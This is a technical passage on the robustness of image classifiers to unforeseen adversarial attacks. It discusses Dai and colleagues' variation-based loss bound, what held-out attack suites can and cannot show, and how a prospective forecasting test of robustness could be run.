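Dai and colleagues also asked when robustness to a known attack must carry over to an unknown one. Let $S$ be the source threat model, which the developer trains against, and $T$ the target threat model, which the attacker uses. They assume that $T$ contains every alteration in $S$ and more. If the new attack is warping, for example, $T$ allows warping as well as the original noise. For a threat model $N$, the loss of classifier $f$ is

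$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

They split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final classifier $g$, which turns those numbers into class scores. The variation of $h$ is the average distance between the two most different feature lists that an attacker can produce from the same picture:

$$\mathcal{V}(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

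The bound on the increase in loss is then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h, T)$$

Here $\sigma$ limits how fast the class scores can change as the features change, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change as the class scores change.

The bound comes from comparing two altered versions of each picture, the worst in $T$ and the worst in $S$. Both belong to $T$, so the distance between their features is at most the largest such distance within $T$ for that picture. Multiplying this largest distance by $\sigma$ limits the difference in class scores, and multiplying the result by $\rho$ limits the difference in loss. Averaging over pictures gives the bound.

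In most of their experiments, Dai and colleagues use the logits as the features, so $\sigma = 1$ and, for cross-entropy loss, $\rho = \sqrt{2}$. If the variation over $T$ is 2, the loss can rise by at most about 2.8. But a classifier that gives each of ten classes the same probability has a loss of 2.3, so this bound would not rule out a model that does worse than guessing.

A more basic problem is that the right-hand side depends on $T$, which the developer doesn't know. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function $s$, which increases with its input, approaches zero as its input does, and satisfies

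$$s(\mathcal{V}(h, S)) \ge \mathcal{V}(h, T)$$

for every feature extractor in the chosen class. If such a function exists, reducing the variation over the known attack also tightens the bound for the unknown one.

An expansion function $s$, which bounds a network's variation over the target attack $T$ by its variation over the source attack $S$, doesn't always exist. If $S$ contains only the unaltered picture, the variation over $S$ is zero for every network, while the variation over $T$ can be anything. Accuracy on unaltered pictures therefore guarantees nothing about attacks without further restrictions on the network. Dai and colleagues proved that a linear expansion function exists between Lp attacks for linear features that don't stretch some directions vastly more than others. For neural networks, they have only measurements. For each source attack, they saved 315 versions of 15 ResNet-18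 networks during training, and a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded all the measured variations between L2 and L∞ noise. They fitted that line using known targets, so it can't be used to determine $s$ for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

Dai and colleagues warn that the bound can be loose and may predict unforeseen loss poorly. It is more useful for guiding training. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with L2 noise, one with variation regularization and one without. The two had similar accuracy under the training attack, 67.4% and 66.7%. When the attacker could also use StAdv, accuracy was 34.4% with regularization and 0.8% without it. Regularization lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.5% to 85.2%.

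### Screening, ranking and guaranteeing

Held-out scores are most reliable when they reveal failures. If snow fools a model on nearly every picture and people can still recognise the pictures, the model has a serious weakness, whatever attackers invent later. The two weakest models on the older ImageNet-UA attacks were also the weakest on the new ones, which suggests that broad failure tends to persist. A good score is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because the model may have a weakness that the suite doesn't cover.

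Held-out scores can rank models that differ greatly in robustness, such as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a standard one. They are unreliable for ranking strong models, whose order can change when an evaluator adds or drops a single attack. A ranking is more trustworthy if the leader is ahead on several unrelated attack families and the models are of similar kinds. Past correlations are a weak guide for a new kind of defence, so the developer has to test it directly on as many attack families as possible.

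Held-out scores can't provide a **guarantee**. Suppose a model passes all eight attacks in a suite, with some accuracy threshold defining a pass. If attacks were independent random draws, the largest failure rate $q$ still compatible with this result at 95% confidence would satisfy

$$(1 - q)^8 = 0.05$$

which gives $q \approx 31\%$. The model would have to pass 59 attacks in a row to bring this below 5%. An attacker who searches for a weakness needs only one method that works, however rare such methods are. Repeated tuning on a public suite weakens the evidence further.

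### How a prospective test would work

Most of this evidence is retrospective, since the predictions come from people who could already see the results. A prospective test would record the predictions before anyone wrote the new attacks:

1. Organizers freeze a varied set of models, including some with unusual kinds of training, and publish their scores on an existing suite.
2. Forecasters register each model's expected accuracy on the new attacks, its expected rank and a range of uncertainty. Simple forecasts based only on accuracy on unaltered pictures, or only on accuracy under L∞ noise, serve as baselines.
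3. One team writes new attacks without seeing the models or their scores. A second team has full access and tries to find attacks that break particular models.
4. Other people check that the attacked pictures keep their labels, and the organizers check that each search works properly on each model.
5. The organizers publish the results for every attack that passes these checks, including attacks that turn out to be weak.

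The first team's attacks would test whether held-out scores predict robustness to new attacks. Comparing them with the second team's attacks would measure how much the attacker's deliberate choice matters.

The organizers should score accuracy forecasts and rankings separately. Suppose the forecast accuracies for three models are 30, 20 and 10%, and the measured accuracies are 12, 14 and 2%. The forecasts are poor estimates of accuracy, with an average error of 10.7 percentage points, but they order two of the three pairs correctly. A suite adds information only if its forecasts beat the simple baselines.

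Such a test would need many attacks to distinguish models with similar robustness. The difference between DINOv2 and the L∞-trained ViT-base has a standard deviation of 22.5 points across the core attacks. If the spread were similar across ten new attacks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the test could confirm only gaps of roughly 14 points or more.

The two versions of ImageNet-UA come fairly close to this design, because Kang and colleagues recommended L2 training before the four later attacks appeared. But they registered no numerical forecast, and the teams that wrote the two suites overlapped. The trend lines in *OODRobustBench* are numerical forecasts that anyone can check against models released since. That would test whether the lines hold for new defences but not for new attacks, because Li and colleagues fitted them using the same six attacks.
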